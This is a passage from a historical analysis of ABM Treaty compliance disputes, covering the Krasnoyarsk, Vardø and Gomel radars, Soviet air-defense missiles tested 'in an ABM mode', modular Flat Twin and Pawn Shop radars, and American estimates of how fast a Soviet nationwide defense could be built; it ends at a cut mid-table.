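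The trade would also have given the Soviet Union a head start, because a halt would have left the Krasnoyarsk buildings standing. The United States would have had to rely on radars from the early 1960s for warning of an attack over the Arctic. It would also have conceded that its radars were comparable to an obvious violation. But refusing had a drawback too, because construction near Krasnoyarsk continued after the offer.

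Moscow gave up the condition in 1988. According to the Los Angeles Times, Viktor Karpov did not mention Thule or Fylingdales when he offered that July to dismantle the Krasnoyarsk radar. A few weeks later in Geneva, a Soviet official named Roslyakov told an American negotiator that the link "had been essentially dropped". According to the State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation to the Nuclear and Space Talks in Geneva*, Roslyakov thought the Americans had missed a significant concession. He had also called the Krasnoyarsk radar a stupid mistake and said the people responsible for it were dead.

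The Soviet Union still asked for matching gestures at the two American radars that autumn, but by early 1990 Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze was asking only for inspections. In February 1990 the United States agreed to let Soviet experts visit both sites as a confidence-building measure. A visit could help show whether the radars had equipment for directing interceptors, but it could not settle whether a new radar at an old site counted as a new deployment, because neither side disputed what stood there.

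### Verification, space debris and Vardø

The disputes over the treaty's exceptions for verification and space tracking were different because the two sides disagreed about what a radar was for. In 1975 the Soviet Union suggested that Cobra Dane, a large phased array under construction on Shemya Island at the far end of the Aleutians, was an ABM radar in an illegal location, partly because many of its electronic parts had been produced for Safeguard's Missile Site Radar. The United States answered that Cobra Dane was a verification radar that might also give early warning and track satellites.

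Shemya's location supported the American account. It is well placed for watching the end of Soviet missile tests, but it lies 1,500 km from the Alaskan mainland and about 4,200 km from the rest of the United States. Moscow did not raise the matter again until 1984, when it was answering American charges of Soviet violations.

The radar at Vardø, in the far northeast of Norway, was a harder case. It stood about 60 km from the Russian border and was a joint project of the Norwegian intelligence service and the US Air Force. The Americans called it Have Stare and the Norwegians called it Globus II. According to the Norwegian newspaper Bergens Tidende (2000), Norway's official account was that the radar would monitor, track and catalog objects in space and help Norwegian intelligence watch the country's interests in the north. In public, officials in both countries emphasized space debris, which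 endangers satellites.

Have Stare was a dish radar, as Bergens Tidende also reported, so Agreed Statement F did not apply and the United States did not strictly need the statement's exception for space tracking. The radar's legality still depended on its purpose, because Article VI(b) would have forbidden an American early-warning radar in Norway and Article IX an ABM radar.

In April 2000 the Russian Foreign Ministry said that the Have Stare radar at Vardø was meant to monitor ballistic missile launches and had taken part in American ABM tests before its move to Norway. The Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies in Russia quoted the statement. In The Moscow Times' *Russia Says U.S. Radar Violates ABM Treaty*, an unnamed Russian general called Vardø "the last link" in a chain of radars that would let an American defense find and destroy Russian missiles in flight. He found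 this especially outrageous after the American campaign against Krasnoyarsk. The US Defense Department denied that the radar was, or would become, part of any missile defense.

Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and an expert on missile defense radars, thought the Russians had the stronger case. He told the newspaper that a radar for debris would make more sense nearer the equator. A satellite never passes over latitudes higher than the tilt of its orbit, so a radar at Vardø, at 70 degrees north, misses many objects in low orbit that a radar near the equator would eventually detect. Vardø can still track debris in polar orbits, which often passes nearby, but it is much better suited to observing Russia's northern submarines and the missiles Russia test-fires from Plesetsk.

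Statements by Norwegian officials also weakened the debris explanation. Defense Minister Eldbjørg Løwer described the radars at Vardø as debris monitors but declined to comment on their intelligence role, which was secret. A senior official in Norwegian defense intelligence said that anyone who gave it a little thought would know the radar had such a role.

Globus II could gather intelligence without being part of a missile defense. Cobra Dane also watched missile tests, and the treaty allowed radars for verification. But Postol worried that the same observations could serve both intelligence and missile defense. He thought Globus II could follow warheads and decoys for 10 to 15 minutes and record how each reflected radar waves, and a missile defense could use those records to tell them apart. He therefore said the radar violated the spirit of the treaty.

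The Russian general's claim goes beyond this evidence, because collecting data for a future defense is not the same as guiding its interceptors. In 1998, Podvig had doubted that Have Stare would be crucial to missile defense. He thought it could warn of launches from submarines in the Barents Sea, and that a radar meant for this would clearly violate the treaty. But he expected Russia to have great difficulty proving that this was the radar's purpose.

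Postol suggested that the United States and Norway either tear the radar down or promise to switch it off during Russian missile tests. Russia could have checked such a promise by listening for the radar's signals. But switching the radar off would have meant losing observations that also helped verify arms agreements. The Russian Defense Ministry did not plan to ask for an inspection, which could not have shown where the data went.

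The treaty ended before the two sides settled the matter. The Air Force had expected the radar to become fully operational in late 2002, several months after the American withdrawal took effect. Drollette (2017) reports that the official purpose of a newer radar at Vardø, Globus 3, was again to track space debris, and that Postol again had doubts.

### From warning to missile defense

After the treaty ended, the United States used several of the disputed radars for missile defense. *Sensors and Command and Control*, a survey by the Washington research center CSIS, dates the conversion of the California Pave Paws radar to 2005, Fylingdales to 2007 and Thule to 2009. Cobra Dane, whose tracking data was accurate enough for launching interceptors, had joined the missile defense system in 2004. By 2017 the Air Force was converting the Massachusetts radar and another at Clear, Alaska. An official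 told Air Force Materiel Command that missile defense was "the main purpose" of these upgrades.

The upgrades do not show that the Thule radar of 1987 could have directed a missile defense. According to CSIS, the converted warning radars still have little ability to tell warheads from decoys, because they work at long wavelengths. The American system relies on other radars for that. Its interceptors also carry their own sensors for the final approach, so they can use a less precise track than Spartan or Sprint could.

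The Soviet Union was nevertheless right that a permitted warning radar could become part of a missile defense without major construction. The conversions consisted mostly of new software. The one at Thule took two years and mainly changed the data-processing hardware and software, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Upgraded Thule Radar Operational*. The Pechora radar, by comparison, had taken nine years to build. Very little of the work at Thule would have been visible to satellites.

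## Soviet air defenses as a way around the limits

A missile defense needs interceptors as well as radars, and the Soviet Union already had thousands of launchers that the treaty did not count, for surface-to-air missiles (SAMs) designed to shoot down aircraft. Article VI forbade both countries to give SAMs the ability to counter strategic ballistic missiles, but it did not limit their number, and the negotiators never agreed on how much capability would violate the ban. If SAM crews used data from the large warning radars to locate incoming warheads, some of the missiles might intercept them. The Soviet Union would then have a thin nationwide defense, and satellites would show only air-defense sites that had stood there for years.

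### What a warhead demands that an aircraft does not

A heavy bomber flies at about 250 meters per second, seldom above 15 km, and reflects radar waves strongly. An intercontinental warhead arrives from space at about 7 km per second, nearly thirty times as fast, and its narrow cone reflects very little. Radar range grows with the fourth root of a target's apparent size. If the bomber has an apparent size of 100 square meters and the warhead 0.1, a radar with just enough power to detect the bomber at 300 km detects the warhead at only 53 km. The bomber takes 20 minutes to fly the 300 km, while the warhead covers the 53 km in less than eight seconds.

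The interceptor has to fly out in whatever time is left. If a target heads straight for the launcher at speed v, the radar detects it at range R, the battery needs a time t to fire, and the interceptor averages a speed u, the two meet at a distance of

D = u(R − vt)/(u + v)

If the battery fires after a three-second delay and its interceptor averages 1 km per second, it could intercept the bomber 239 km away, provided the missile can fly that far. It would intercept the warhead 4 km away, at a height of 1.5 km if the warhead descends at the usual 22 degrees. A warhead set to explode in the air over a city would probably already have done so.

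If a large radar predicts the warhead's path well enough for the SAM radar to search only a hundredth of its usual area, the SAM radar's range rises by a factor of 3.2, to 169 km. The interceptor would then meet the warhead farther out, 18 km from the launcher and 7 km above the ground. An interceptor as fast as Sprint, which averaged about 2 km per second, would meet it 33 km away. At these heights the air has already slowed the lighter decoys, so the battery would waste fewer shots on them.

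| Target | Detection range | Time to arrival | Meeting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomber | 300 km | 20 minutes | 239 km |
| Warhead, SAM radar alone | 53 km | 8 seconds | 4 km |
| Warhead, with data from a large radar | 169 km | 24 seconds | 18 km |

Some real air-defense radars would do better than this, because designers give them extra power to overcome jamming or find smaller aircraft. Even so, data from a large radar helps the battery find the warhead but does not help much with following it. To guide the interceptor, the SAM radar must measure the warhead's position precisely many times a second, and the warhead returns only a thousandth of the bomber's echo. The interceptor could not reach a warhead aimed at a point 40 km from the launcher. The metal fragments that bring down an airplane might not stop a reentry vehicle, which has to withstand the heat of reentry, so the interceptor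 might need a nuclear warhead. Most SAMs also steer with fins, which work poorly in the thin air above about 30 km.

### The SA-5 at Sary Shagan

The first SAM to worry American analysts was the SA-5, a long-range missile they originally called the Tallinn system, after the Estonian capital. McNamara was almost certainly referring to the SA-5 when he told President Johnson about a second Soviet system with some possible ABM capability. In a top-secret study of Soviet missile defense, analysts considered it "very unlikely" that the Soviets would convert the SA-5 into an ABM. They still wanted to watch for a conversion, because it could change the Soviet defense relatively quickly. They thought American forces were designed conservatively enough not to be very vulnerable to such surprises.

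The same worry helps explain why the United States objected in July 1970 to more SAMs around the Hen House warning radars. Extra SAMs would have protected the radars, but they would also have put launchers next to them, where it was easiest to pass on tracking data.

After the treaty, attention turned to the Soviet ABM test range at Sary Shagan. The CIA's *Square Pair Radars at Sary-Shagan R&D Radar Facility 3, USSR* describes a suspicious arrangement there. Two Square Pair radars, the type that tracks targets and guides missiles for the SA-5, stood on concrete pads beside two large radars. The facility lay between two others that photo analysts linked to ABM work. But the Square Pairs appeared to lack the antennas for sending commands to a missile, and the analysts saw no modifications. Both faced the support buildings and would have had to turn northwest, toward the center of the range,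 to work effectively. The arrangement suggested that Soviet engineers wanted to try the two kinds of radar together, but it did not show that the SA-5 radar could do anything new.

In 1973 and 1974, American intelligence observed an SA-5 radar operating at Sary Shagan during ABM tests. This was more serious, because upgrading the SA-5 would begin with finding out how well its radar could track a warhead. The radar could also have been there for an innocent reason, since a test range needs radars to record each missile's path and confirm that it stays within safe limits, and an air-defense radar can do both.

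The United States raised the matter at a special session of the Standing Consultative Commission in early 1975, and the Soviet Union soon stopped the activity. Graybeal, the American commissioner at the time, discussed the case with the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in a secret 1979 hearing, which the Senate soon made public as *Briefing on SALT I Compliance*. He ranked eight American complaints about Soviet compliance by their importance to American security and put this one first, ahead of disputes over missile silos and the size of new Soviet missiles. He also cited it as an example of a sensitive issue that the two sides had clarified without the United States revealing how it had gathered its information.

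In Washington, the issue became part of a dispute over the next arms agreement, which President Ford and Brezhnev had outlined at Vladivostok in November 1974. Henry Kissinger and James Schlesinger, the secretary of defense, expected Senator Henry Jackson to use loopholes in the first agreements against the new one. Their list of four issues included the SA-5 radar.

The Soviet Union may have stopped quickly because the activity was unimportant to it, or because its engineers had already learned what they wanted. In a 1978 report on compliance, American officials came closer to the first explanation. They placed the activity in a gray area but wrote that the SA-5 would need much more testing, "and testing significantly different in form", before it could serve as an ABM. The rest of the system would also have needed extensive changes that American intelligence could have observed, and there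 had been none.

### Defining "tested in an ABM mode"

The protest relied on the ban on tests "in an ABM mode", a phrase the treaty does not define. The American interpretation of April 7, 1972, recorded in *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements*, covered only tests after the signing, so any earlier work on the SA-5 did not count.

The ban on testing air defenses in an ABM mode applied to missiles as well as radars. The United States would consider a missile tested in an ABM mode if it flew against a target on a path like a strategic missile's, flew in conjunction with an ABM test at the same range, or reached an altitude where air defenses would have no targets. Radars used for range safety and instrumentation were exempt, and the Soviet Union could claim this exemption for the SA-5 radar.

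The two governments agreed on a definition in 1978 and tightened the rules again in 1985. They kept the 1978 text secret, but the US government later described much of it.

| Date | Status | Main rules for air-defense radars |
|---|---|---|
| April 1972 | American statement, not binding on the Soviet Union | No measurements on a warhead-like target during reentry or in conjunction with an ABM test; safety and instrumentation radars exempt |
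| 1978 | Agreed statement, secret | No guiding of ABM interceptors, and no tracking of strategic missiles in conjunction with an ABM radar that is guiding an interceptor; no concurrent tests of air-defense and ABM components at one range; no measurements on strategic missiles by air-defense radars serving as instruments |
| 1985 | Common understanding | Reportedly, no launches of ABM interceptors at a range, or of strategic missiles toward it, while air-defense components operate there |

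The 1978 definition was narrower than the American definition of 1972. Under it, a radar that only tracked a warhead was not "tested in an ABM mode" unless an ABM radar was guiding an interceptor at the same time. The two governments compensated with separate promises on concurrent tests and on instrumentation, which largely closed the exemption that had caused the problem.

However, the Soviet Union was soon operating air-defense radars at Sary Shagan in somewhat different ways, and the United States complained again. In response, the 1985 understanding reportedly banned almost any operation of air-defense equipment during a test. A country could still track aircraft for safety, or defend the range against possibly hostile aircraft, but it had to report each case and explain it in detail. This rule is much easier to verify than the earlier ones because an observer only has to establish that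 a radar is transmitting, not what it is measuring or why.

Graybeal had warned the senators in 1979 that precise limits on testing could invite the other side "to design around the limitations", while general language left the United States freer to challenge whatever it found. The later complaints partly support him. But general language also lets each side keep its own interpretation. In February 1990 the George H. W. Bush administration applied the American statement of 1972 and reported that the Soviet Union had "probably" violated the ban on tests, although the administration knew of no violation of the 1978 definition. Graybeal had told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the United States could not rely on such unilateral statements to influence the Soviets.

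The test rules also made undetected cheating less useful. Graybeal pointed out that a country that cheats ends up with a less reliable weapon if it cannot test it in the best way. A Soviet commander could not have had much confidence in an SA-5 that had never hit anything like an American warhead.

### The SA-10 and SA-12

The next SAMs were harder to dismiss as potential missile defenses. The SA-10 protected important targets in the Soviet Union against bombers and cruise missiles. Cruise missiles are much smaller targets than bombers, so a radar that can find them is closer to being able to find a warhead. If a cruise missile has an apparent size of one square meter, a radar designed to detect it can detect a 0.1-square-meter warhead at 56 percent of the distance at which it detects the missile. A radar designed for a 100-square-meter bomber can detect the warhead at only 18 percent of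 the distance at which it detects the bomber. The Soviet Union also reportedly deployed a mobile SA-10, which was harder to count.

The SA-12 was a mobile weapon for defending armies in the field, meant to stop missiles as well as aircraft. The treaty allowed defenses against short-range missiles as long as they could not intercept strategic ones. The Soviet Union reportedly tested the larger of the SA-12's two versions against the SS-12, a ballistic missile with a range of about 900 km. The Reagan administration called the SA-12 "the key Soviet SAM system of concern".

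These tests were less demanding than they sound. On the most efficient path, a ballistic missile that travels through an angle φ around the earth's center needs a speed of

v = √(2gr·sin(φ/2)/(1 + sin(φ/2)))

where g is the acceleration of gravity at the surface and r the earth's radius. For 900 km this gives about 2.9 km per second, and for 10,000 km about 7.2 km per second. Even Poseidon, the slowest and shortest-range American strategic missile still in service in 1990, flew more than four times as far as the SS-12 and reached twice its speed. In the earlier example with data from a large radar, the battery would meet an SS-12 warhead 41 km away if it had the same apparent size, instead of 18 km for an intercontinental one.

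The SA-12 reportedly intercepted its target only once in 20 attempts. At that rate, and if the shots were independent, a battery would need to fire 45 missiles for a 90% chance of hitting one warhead. Engineers often fix the causes of early failures, so the finished missile may have been considerably better. But tests against the SS-12 ended after the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which eliminated the SS-12 and banned its test flights. After that, the Soviet Union tested against missiles with ranges of no more than 500 km, which are even slower.

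The Bush administration reported in February 1990 that the SA-10 and SA-12 "may have some ABM capabilities", but admitted that the evidence was insufficient. It did not charge that the Soviet Union had tested either missile in an ABM mode. The wording was cautious partly because, as the administration acknowledged, virtually every air-defense missile has some ability against warheads. The administration said the treaty was meant to exclude only a "meaningful" ability with "military significance", but neither government had ever defined that threshold numerically. The United States also had a reason not to set the threshold very low, because it was upgrading its own Patriot air-defense missile to stop short-range missiles.

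### Lee's argument and the replies

William T. Lee, a former analyst of Soviet military production at the Defense Intelligence Agency, thought that the Soviet Union had used this loophole to build its nationwide defense. He explained why in the National Security Archive's *Interview with William Lee* (1996) and in a 1997 book, where he also said that the treaty had never been a valid contract.

Lee told the National Security Archive that the Soviet leaders "just built upon our own self-deception". His account began with the summit of June 1967, where McNamara lectured the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, on the dangers of missile defense. According to Lee, Soviet leaders had just reviewed their own ABM program and found it a dead end. They also realized that the CIA thought the SA-5 was purely an air-defense missile, when it was designed to stop both aircraft and missiles. Lee said they therefore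 negotiated a treaty to halt the American program while they deployed the SA-5 across the Soviet Union, followed by the SA-10 and a new generation of large radars.

The argument has strengths. The launchers existed in large numbers and the radars were being built, so the Soviet Union would not have needed a visible breakout. Even a weak defense could be worth having if a Soviet first strike had already destroyed many American missiles. Lee also had reason to distrust the official estimates. By his account, he warned McNamara in 1966 that the Soviet Union would put several separately aimed warheads on its missiles to destroy American missiles on the ground, and McNamara did not believe him. Flight tests of four such missiles began in 1973.

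Others pointed to the heights at which the Soviet Union tested its SAMs. Robert Jastrow, an American space scientist, said that it had begun testing them at around 100,000 feet (30 km) almost as soon as the treaty was signed. *Siberian radar facility called most serious ABM violation* (Gertz, 1985) quotes his argument that "No airplane flies at 100,000 feet, but missiles do". The Heritage Foundation's *Soviet SALT Cheating* makes the same charge but dates the start of the tests to the Carter administration, which took office in 1977. Under the American interpretation of 1972, a test at a height where no aircraft fly would count as an ABM test. However, the American SR-71 reconnaissance plane flew above 80,000 feet (24 km), and a missile designed to hit it needs some margin in altitude, so a high test flight alone cannot show whether the engineers had aircraft or warheads in mind.

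The main reply to Lee is that the Soviet Union never ran the tests such a defense would need. As far as American intelligence knew, no Soviet air-defense radar had guided an ABM interceptor or, since the 1978 agreement, tracked a strategic missile while an ABM radar guided an interceptor. Lee could answer that American intelligence had missed things before. But the defense would have required many trials, because hundreds of batteries had to take data from distant radars, divide up targets and fire within seconds, and test flights of long-range missiles were among the activities the United States watched most closely.

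The SA-5 was also poorly suited to a secret national missile defense. Its radar turned mechanically and followed one target at a time, the same weakness that had led the Americans to give up Nike-Zeus. The warning radars would have given it only rough data, and nuclear explosions could have blinded them. By 1990 Moscow was also selling the SA-5 to countries such as Libya, which it would have been unlikely to do if the system were the core of a secret defense.

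Soviet records provide indirect evidence against Lee. *Very modest expectations*, a 2012 analysis of a document in Vitaly Katayev's papers, examines the ABM system around Moscow as it stood in 1985. It says the Soviet military never expected the system to offer more than a very modest ability to intercept warheads. Lee agreed that the system was poor, and said it had no capability against missiles with several warheads until 1977, but he thought the real effort had gone into the SAMs. However, the Moscow system had purpose-built interceptors and battle-management radars. If these achieved little, air-defense missiles with worse data were unlikely to achieve more.

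Lee was right that SAMs linked to large radars would have had some ability to intercept warheads, and that the United States could not verify that they had none. His larger claim, that they amounted to a working national defense, has weaker support. It relies partly on his reconstruction of Soviet motives, such as his statement that Soviet leaders had learned of the CIA's mistake from McNamara's statements and "probably" from intelligence. Lee correctly predicted the new Soviet warheads, which is a reason to consider his views but is not evidence about the SA-5.

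### Why the radar limits carried more weight

Soviet negotiators opposed the obvious remedy, which was to limit the SAMs themselves. They were determined to keep air defenses out of the treaty because the United States had hundreds of bombers that could carry nuclear weapons to Soviet cities. A limit would also have been hard to define, because the features that make a SAM more useful against incoming warheads include its computer programs, its fuze and its own warhead, none of which shows in a satellite photograph. A simple cap on launchers would have left the Soviet Union exposed to bombers without revealing what the remaining launchers could do.

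The large radars were the part of the combination that the United States could see and count. The Department of Defense's *Limitations on Modern ABM Radar Complexes*, a paper on the American proposal of July 27, 1971, says the aim was to prevent "a radar infrastructure that could be used for a nationwide ABM defense". That wording covers any interceptor that might use the radars, including one the treaty did not count. Officials had the same concern twelve years later, when they protested the Krasnoyarsk radar. According to a secret government report that Gertz quoted, the basic American objective was to keep large phased arrays outside the ABM limits from becoming a base for a national defense.

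A legal border radar could still pass data to SAMs, but the rule on location made the data less useful. For a target 1,500 km inland, a Pechora-class radar at the border loses track of the warhead more than five minutes before impact. In that time, an error of 50 meters per second in the warhead's measured speed becomes a position error of at least 15 km, and the SAM radar has to search that whole area. The Krasnoyarsk radar would have lost track of a warhead aimed at the missile field behind it little more than a minute before impact. The same speed error would have produced a position error of only about 4 km, leaving the SAM radar less than a tenth of the area to search.

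## Flat Twin and Pawn Shop, radars that could be put up in months

The radar limits gave warning because a radar fit for missile defense took years to build. In the 1970s the Soviet Union began testing two ABM radars that American analysts called Flat Twin and Pawn Shop. These took far less time to put up because crews could ship them in pieces and assemble them on a prepared site.

Flat Twin, the larger of the two, was a phased array that American intelligence first observed in 1971. Its modules could travel by truck, rail or aircraft. Military Periscope, a reference service on weapons, reports that crews needed six to eight weeks to take the radar apart, move it and reassemble it at a new prepared site. Other estimates ran to several months. Pawn Shop fit in a van-sized container.

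Both radars apparently belonged to the S-225 system, whose interceptors carried nuclear warheads. Flat Twin tracked the incoming warheads, and Pawn Shop guided the interceptors, according to Military Periscope's *Pawn Shop missile guidance radar*. Together they did the same close-in work as Safeguard's Missile Site Radar.

The radar the Soviet Union was building for its real missile defense at the time took much longer to put up. The CIA's *Moscow ABM System and Related RDT&E and Missile Early Warning Facilities* describes it as a four-sided building near Pushkino, north of Moscow, with a base about 150 meters square. Workers were clearing the ground by May 1978, and the building was still unfinished in 1983. Analysts could not tell what it was for until July 1980.

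### From Sary Shagan to Kamchatka

In 1975 the Soviet Union took apart a Flat Twin at the Sary Shagan test range and moved it some 5,800 km to the Kamchatka Peninsula, where Soviet long-range missiles landed in tests. The move took months, and the radar was in place by October.

The United States treated the move mainly as a question of location. Article IV allowed ABM radars for testing, but only at "current or additionally agreed test ranges", and the Soviet delegation had not listed its ranges in 1972. According to a State Department report of July 1979, reprinted in a U.S. Senate hearing record, an older ABM radar already stood on Kamchatka, so Moscow could argue that the peninsula had been an ABM test range when the treaty was signed.

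Soviet officials argued much the same in the Standing Consultative Commission. The Americans did not think the new radar mattered strategically, but they wanted a clear record. The Soviet side eventually acknowledged Kamchatka as an ABM test range and confirmed that its only other one was Sary Shagan. The two governments also clarified how either could establish a new range. Without such a rule, a country could have put an ABM radar almost anywhere and called the site a test range afterward.

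The settlement did not address how quickly the two radars had been moved, and no American administration before Reagan's raised their mobility in the commission.

### Neither mobile nor slow

Article V forbids mobile land-based ABM systems and components. In a common understanding recorded with the treaty, the two sides agreed that this covered launchers and radars that were "not permanent fixed types". The American negotiators were worried about equipment like that of the Soviet SA-2 air-defense missile, which crews could pack up and quickly reassemble elsewhere. They reportedly considered a component mobile if it could be moved in a week or less.

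Declassified records show that they gave the Soviet delegation a similar explanation of the term. Mobile systems were those "designed to be moved frequently during their service life". The wording did not necessarily rule out "a system transported from a factory to a site."

Flat Twin was not mobile by these standards, since moving it took at least six weeks, compared with the negotiators' one week. Pawn Shop is harder to classify. A van is easy to move, but nobody had reported a Pawn Shop moving before the Soviet Union began dismantling the radars in the winter of 1986–87.

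The treaty's wording better supports a strict reading. A modular radar is fixed while it operates, but it is hardly permanent if crews can take it apart and use it on the other side of the country. The negotiators had been thinking of equipment that could move in days and concrete buildings that took years to build, so the treaty had no category for Flat Twin, which fell between the two.

American officials judged the two radars differently over the years, although the radars themselves changed little:

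| Date | American judgment |
|---|---|
| 1978 | "Clearly not mobile", because crews could not readily move the components about or hide them |
| December 1987 | Evidence ambiguous, but development and testing "a potential violation" |
| February 1990 | Pawn Shop "road-mobile"; Flat Twin neither truly mobile nor immobile; no charge of a potential violation |

In their 1978 judgment, the officials wrote that a "single operational site would take about half a year to construct", while a nationwide system "would take a matter of years to build." The half year is longer than Military Periscope's six to eight weeks, presumably because it includes preparing the site and installing the rest of the system. *Getting Ready for SALT*, a speech from about 1979, repeats the six-month figure and concludes that such a site was "not even arguably a mobile system".

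Reagan (1987), in *Soviet Noncompliance With Arms Control Agreements*, instead based the charge of a potential violation on the new components apparently needing "relatively limited special-purpose site preparation". The treaty contains no such test, but the concern was reasonable, because site preparation is the part of the work that satellites can see. The two governments would have had to agree on a minimum construction time to turn the concern into a rule, and they never did.

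The United States had also moved a radar, the SMR, from place to place on its Kwajalein range. In August 1988, the State Department instructed American delegates to answer any Soviet complaint by saying that the SMR only took measurements during tests and was not an ABM radar, so the treaty did not restrict its movements.

### The radar parts at Gomel

By January 1987 Soviet crews were taking apart Flat Twin and Pawn Shop equipment at Sary Shagan. In March American intelligence saw major parts of the original Flat Twin, including every module of its body, at an electronics plant in Gomel, about 550 km southwest of Moscow. A Pawn Shop van was there too, and another had gone to Vnukovo, near Moscow.

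Soviet officials said the parts would serve the civilian economy. The Soviet delegation's *Soviet Statement in Connection with the Third Review of the Treaty* (1988) later specified that the parts were for test grounds where technicians could tune dish antennas.

In a report to Congress on December 2, 1987, Reagan said that the Soviet Union had violated the treaty by "initiating deployment" of an ABM radar outside the permitted areas. He conceded that the radar parts at Gomel were probably not there to defend the city. American inspectors had not yet seen them. According to the Los Angeles Times, the Soviet Union had invited an inspection, which the treaty did not require, and the Americans examined and photographed the equipment at Gomel and near Moscow later that month. They reportedly found the radars disassembled, as Soviet officials had said.

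The legal dispute depended on the meaning of "deployment", which the treaty does not define. Sidney Graybeal, who had led the American negotiators on procedures for dismantling radars, saw no violation. He compared the case to the United States taking a radar from its test range back to a Raytheon plant and leaving it there in pieces. A radar in pieces cannot track a warhead, and only three Flat Twins and three Pawn Shops had ever been seen, all at test ranges.

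The State Department's case was stronger than this comparison suggests, for two reasons. First, Soviet workers had built a pedestal base for the Flat Twin at Gomel, which goes beyond storing its parts. Second, under the secret agreed statement of 1978, a radar of a type tested in an ABM mode could not be deployed outside the permitted areas and test ranges "to carry out any functions". If the work at Gomel counted as deployment, its civilian purpose did not excuse it.

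The pedestal made the American charge defensible, but it was weak evidence of a nationwide defense, because a plant that tested antennas could also have used one. The precedent was the stronger reason to object. When a radar takes years to build, the other side can wait to see what the building becomes, but a modular radar leaves very little warning once the base is ready and the parts are beside it.

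The short assembly time also affected the remedy the United States demanded. In the Krasnoyarsk case, it wanted to restore the original lead time. Taking down a Flat Twin could not do that, because crews could put the same modules up again within weeks. The United States therefore asked the Soviet Union to cut up or crush all the parts at Gomel, along with the pedestal base.

At the treaty's review conference in August 1988, the U.S. government (1988) called the radars "illegally deployed" and reserved the right to respond. The Soviet delegation denied any violation but offered a "radical solution" for the remaining parts. It also proposed general procedures for dismantling ABM radars at test ranges, and such procedures might have prevented the dispute. American delegates had instructions not to answer until the Soviet Union had resolved the Krasnoyarsk and Gomel cases.

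In September Viktor Karpov offered to destroy the Gomel parts as part of a bargain over Krasnoyarsk. William Burns, the American arms control director, doubted that Washington would be interested, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* (1988). In October the Soviet Union offered to destroy them anyway. The two governments agreed on procedures in December, and Soviet crews destroyed the parts that winter. In February 1990 the Bush administration reported that the violation had ended but complained that the Soviet Union had not followed some of the procedures.

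The treaty arguably worked well in this episode. Satellites found a few truckloads of equipment, inspectors visited even though the treaty gave them no right to, and the Soviet Union destroyed parts that it insisted were legal. But this took more than a year and a half from the first sighting, and the United States estimated that a complete site took about half a year to build. Diplomacy at that pace could deal with a radar that was slow to build, like the one near Krasnoyarsk, but a country deploying modular radars could have finished several rounds of construction in that time.

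### Many sites at once

A faster radar is most dangerous if a country can build many of them at the same time. Suppose that a nationwide defense needs N sites, that each takes a time τ to build, and that crews can work on k sites at once. If they work in equal batches, the whole network takes

T = τN/k

For a defense of 60 sites, a number chosen only for illustration, at half a year per site:

| Sites under construction at once | Time for the whole network |
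|---|---|
| 5 | 6 years |
| 20 | 18 months |
| 60 | 6 months |

T cannot be shorter than τ, however many crews a country has. If a radar takes six years to build, the other side has at least six years between the first work and a complete network. A modular radar reduces this minimum to half a year, and any further warning depends on how many crews, radars and interceptors the country has ready. In 1978, American officials could still expect a nationwide system to take years, because the Soviet Union had only a few test radars and no known network of prepared sites.

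Those conditions could change partly out of sight, because a factory can make radar modules indoors and store them in a warehouse. If the sites are also ready, the only visible stage left is moving and assembling the radars, which may take just six to eight weeks. Evidence of prepared sites would therefore have been more alarming than a single Flat Twin on Kamchatka or in Gomel.

In 1985 Gertz reported such evidence, quoting an American intelligence expert on the discovery of six large silos at various points in the Soviet Union that were believed to be sites for "pop-up" Flat Twins. The claim is doubtful. According to the same account, Flat Twins were already working with the interceptors around Moscow, but the Soviet Union never deployed them there. Reagan's report of December 1987 also lists the activities that suggested a nationwide defense but omits the silos, which would have been among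 the strongest items on the list.

Building many sites also makes secrecy harder. If each of 60 sites had an independent 90 percent chance of escaping notice, the chance that all of them would escape is about 1 in 550. But finding one site does not show how many others exist, and the discovery may come too late. American analysts had missed the Krasnoyarsk radar for at least a year and a half, three times as long as it would take to put up a modular site.

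Watching the radars themselves was even less reliable. In 1988 the State Department was still asking what had become of one of the three known Pawn Shops, and it considered the Soviet explanations inadequate.

The modular radars would still have worked much better with large radars directing them to targets, and Reagan described large phased-array radars as the part of a territorial defense with the longest lead time. But once the legal radars around the Soviet border were working, the remaining warning time would depend on how long it took to deploy modular sites and interceptors.

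The Soviet Union never built a network of this kind. It left Flat Twin and Pawn Shop out of its modernized Moscow defense and used the big radar at Pushkino instead. By early 1990 it had eliminated the known Pawn Shops, and only two Flat Twins remained, one at each test range.

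## American estimates of how fast a Soviet nationwide defense could be built

From the 1960s to 1990, American officials repeatedly estimated how soon the Soviet Union could have a nationwide missile defense. Their estimates ranged from about five years to well over a decade. Much of the difference came from assumptions about how large the defense would be and whether it would need new large radars. Officials also did not always distinguish what the Soviet Union could build from what it was likely to build.

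### Before and just after the treaty

The American intelligence agencies give their joint judgments in National Intelligence Estimates. In a *National Intelligence Estimate* from the late 1960s, which the State Department later published, analysts expected the Soviet Union to wait for a second-generation system before defending anything beyond Moscow. They thought such a system could start operating between 1973 and 1975. A national defense that could cope with the full American missile force did not appear feasible in the years they covered.

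An American projection from 1972 reportedly put the Soviet Union at 8,000 to 10,000 ABM launchers by 1980 if there was no treaty. That would have meant building at least 1,000 a year. The Moscow system, begun in 1962, had only 64 launchers, according to the CIA. But Soviet industry had already built launchers on this scale for air defense. The *National Intelligence Estimate* of late 1972 counted more than 10,000 launchers for surface-to-air missiles.

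The same analysts thought the Soviet Union could have its first new ABM sites in about a year but would need five years or more to deploy them widely. This left the United States about four years to respond between the first site and a widespread defense. In 1978 American officials likewise expected a long gap between a first site with Flat Twin and Pawn Shop radars and a nationwide system.

### The estimate of 1982

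*The Soviet ABM Program* (Allen, 1981), a memorandum from President Reagan's national security adviser to the director of central intelligence, described serious differences among the agencies over the purpose and scope of Soviet ABM research. The CIA's *Soviet Ballistic Missile Defense* (1982), a National Intelligence Estimate issued that October with contributions from all the main agencies, gave the fullest answer.

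The analysts imagined four defenses of increasing size. Each included 500 launchers around Moscow, and the larger ones added transportable sites elsewhere with Flat Twin and Pawn Shop radars. Even the nationwide versions would protect only the most important military, political and industrial targets. The analysts assumed that the Soviet Union made the necessary production decisions in 1982 and exceeded the treaty's limits from about 1985. They then calculated completion dates for three rates of construction:

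| Total launchers | Fastest | Middle | Slowest |
|---|---|---|---|
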